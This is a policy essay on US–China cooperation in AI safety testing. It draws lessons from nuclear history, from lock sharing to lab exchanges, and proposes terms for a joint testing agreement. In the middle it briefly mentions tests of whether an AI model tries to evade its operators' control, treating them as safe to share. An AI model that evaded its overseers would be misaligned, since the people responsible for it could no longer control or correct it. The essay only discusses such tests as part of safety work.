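In the early 1960s the United States gave Moscow basic designs for permissive action links, the locks against unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. If a Soviet officer had fired a missile without orders, it would probably have hit Americans or their allies, so a better Soviet lock made Americans safer even if Moscow gave nothing in return. The lock did not make a bomb more powerful, and explaining the early versions gave away no weapon secrets.

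The same reasoning seemed to apply when Chinese specialists asked for help with the locks in the 1980s, but Energy Department officials refused, citing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. This was a weak legal reason, because the treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, and it counts China, which exploded its first bomb in 1964, as a nuclear-weapon state. The officials had a better argument if the locks had by then become part of the warhead's design, because explaining them would have meant explaining the warhead.

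RAND offers another explanation, that American and Chinese specialists had too little history of working together. This is only partly convincing, because the Chinese knew Harold Agnew and sent the request through him. They lacked contact with an official with the authority to agree. Participants in today's Track II dialogues have the same problem, however well they know each other.

RAND and Sheehan both favor sharing safety methods that add little to a rival's abilities. The locks easily meet that standard, which suggests that the United States was right to share the technology with Moscow and probably wrong to withhold it from China. The standard works badly for Pakistan, where the locks might have changed how the country used its weapons without improving the weapons themselves. According to RAND, American officials decided against giving Pakistan the technology partly because they feared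 that a country with better control over its weapons would keep more of them ready to fire.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose a shared method cuts the number of accidents per use by 25%, and the rival responds by using its models 50% more in dangerous settings. Accidents would then rise by 12.5%, because 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125. The method reduces the total number of accidents only if dangerous use grows by less than a third. A reviewer therefore has to consider how a rival will use a safer model, as well as how much more the model can do.

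With that addition, the rule sorts some methods fairly clearly. A common form for reporting accidents is safe to share. A test of whether a model tries to evade its operators' control is probably safe too, because no government gains from a model that escapes its own staff. An automatically graded hacking test is a poor choice because a developer can train on it. Some of RAND's other examples are harder to sort. Developers use human ratings to teach a model which answers people prefer, and the technique works equally well for teaching liberal values or the Communist Party's. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases led to more efficient designs, which would help a country short of chips.

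### The case against cooperating

Espionage is the most obvious objection, since a joint test gives intelligence officers a reason to meet the people they want to recruit. But no public evidence connects the 1994 laboratory program with the loss of American warhead secrets. Leaks from the earlier, looser visits are harder to rule out. AI testers can avoid most of this risk by working remotely, which nuclear specialists could not do.

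Critics also point to China's use of American models' answers to train its own models. Refusing joint tests would not stop that, because training on a model's answers requires only ordinary access to the model.

The nuclear history gives no reason to assume that only China would learn from joint testing. Americans gathered intelligence during their own visits to China, and former officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) expect AI talks to give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. The worry has more force where Americans are ahead, as they probably are in elicitation, because visitors can pick up a way of working even when discussion is limited to approved topics.

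The nuclear cases offer a weaker defense against the objection that cooperation gives governments political cover. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who wrote about the coming dialogue for the newsletter ChinaTalk before the September summit, acknowledges that both governments may want to talk and do nothing, either to look responsible or to delay binding rules. The secret test during the Mianyang visit shows that a weapons institute can host a friendly discussion of safety and carry on as before. Nothing in the nuclear cases suggests that talks alone would have changed its plans. If a program had to publish test results each year, outsiders could at least see when it was inactive.

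Cooperation can also take the place of limits. Some American officials valued CORRTEX as a way to delay a complete test ban, but Congress stopped American testing soon after ratification. Neither the United States nor China is offering a binding limit on AI that a joint test could displace. If one of them did, an agreement on testing should not count as a substitute, and that would be easy to write into the agreement.

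### Does a peer need help?

Unlike Russian laboratories in 1992, China does not need American money. American companies have only a narrow lead over Chinese ones at the frontier, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which ChinaFile cites. Beijing may see an offer of help as an attempt to inspect Chinese developers.

In May, AI Safety in China reported that one Chinese expert wants a mutual exchange of evaluation methods and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). But she says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone defines. Kimmel sees a similar attitude in nuclear weapons, where China appears to be building toward parity instead of negotiating limits while it has fewer weapons.

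This is a good reason not to copy the Russian program, in which one side paid and the other gave access to its sites, but a much weaker argument against the 1988 model. The Soviet Union was a nuclear peer and took part because both governments wanted a result and gave access on the same terms. A peer also has more to teach, so the less China needs American help, the less one-sided the learning is likely to be.

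It is less clear what China would want in return. The most obvious answer is advanced chips, but Sheehan argues against trading them for promises on safety, because a government that tests its models only as a concession will do it badly. Chips may also be losing their value as an incentive. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy, as they tried to build their own, though he had an interest in showing that the restrictions did America little harm.

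### What experts think could work

Kimmel asked two groups of experts to rate 12 possible topics for an official dialogue on AI safety. One group was seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other was six people from Track II dialogues or AI safety work. Each expert rated every topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value.

Both groups thought the topics were valuable, but the former officials gave better than even chances to only two of them, nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix security flaws in open-source software. The Track II experts were more optimistic about nearly every topic. The topics that ranked highest on feasibility and value combined were nuclear risk, dangers from non-state groups, biosecurity controls on models, and AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

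The survey is small, and Kimmel found the participants through personal contacts and referrals. In a group of seven, one person who changes a rating from 2 to 5 moves the average by 0.43 points, enough to reorder topics with similar averages. All the officials were American, so their ratings provide little evidence of what Beijing would accept. The experts also rated subjects for discussion, and two governments can usefully discuss biological weapons without being able to run a joint test on them. The highest-rated subjects are among the worst for a first joint test, because the test questions would contain the most dangerous knowledge.

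People who had negotiated with Chinese officials expected less than people who had discussed the same subjects with Chinese scientists. The nuclear record suggests that both groups may be right about the people they dealt with. Scientists from Sarov and Los Alamos got along well for decades, but their governments still ended their joint work.

### Terms for an agreement

An agreement should start with a question that a measurement can settle. In 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages." The pledge soon failed, and Kimmel blames the wording, since neither country trusts the other to judge intent. The 1988 experiment, by contrast, measured how many kilotons an explosion released. Under a first AI agreement, American and Chinese teams could use the same procedure on the same public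 model and check whether their scores are within 5 points of each other.

It also needs a list of what the two sides may exchange. The list could include the models' hashes, the questions, the answers, the scoring software and the number of runs. It should leave out unreleased models, the best elicitation methods and any question about making weapons. Anything not on the list would need written approval from both sides. The 1988 agreement filled 105 pages, so a long list is not a sign of failure. The two sides also need to agree on what terms mean in both languages. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable," he may mean protection from foreign technology as much as protection from accidents. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) notes that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have already produced a shared glossary,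 and negotiators could begin with it.

Both countries should review security before the first exchange and after each round. Each would inspect the other's software, brief its own staff on recruitment attempts, and close every shared account when the round ends. The reviewers should also write down what their country gained and lost. Supporters of the laboratory exchanges had no such record to use in answering the Cox committee in 1999. The Asia Society's warning that "leader-level endorsement without bureaucratic scaffolding produces a channel, not a process" applies here, so the agreement has to name the offices that do this work.

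The last provision is for a spying scandal, which the two countries should expect. It could work like this:

- An accusation suspends only the people and the activity it concerns. Remote work on public models continues.
- Security officials from both sides meet within 30 days.
- The suspended activity resumes after 90 days unless one government ends it in writing and gives a reason.
- Once a year, both sides sign a short statement of what each has gained.

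An annual statement might have prevented the dispute over the words "mutually beneficial" that blocked the restart after 2004. The time limits are only a suggestion, but a fixed date makes resumption the default. In 1999, meetings were postponed and never rescheduled.

No written agreement can force a government to keep talking. China suspended several military and climate dialogues after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. The next year, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese military did not connect the US defense secretary's call on a crisis line. The Shenzhen summit is more hopeful, because it went ahead soon after the New York Times reported that American security services suspected a woman close to the head of Nvidia of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the accusation groundless, Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that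 secrets had been compromised, and Bessent said the presidents did not discuss it. But a summit involves no visiting scientists for Congress to investigate, and neither would a joint test on public models in which each team worked in its own country on its own computers.
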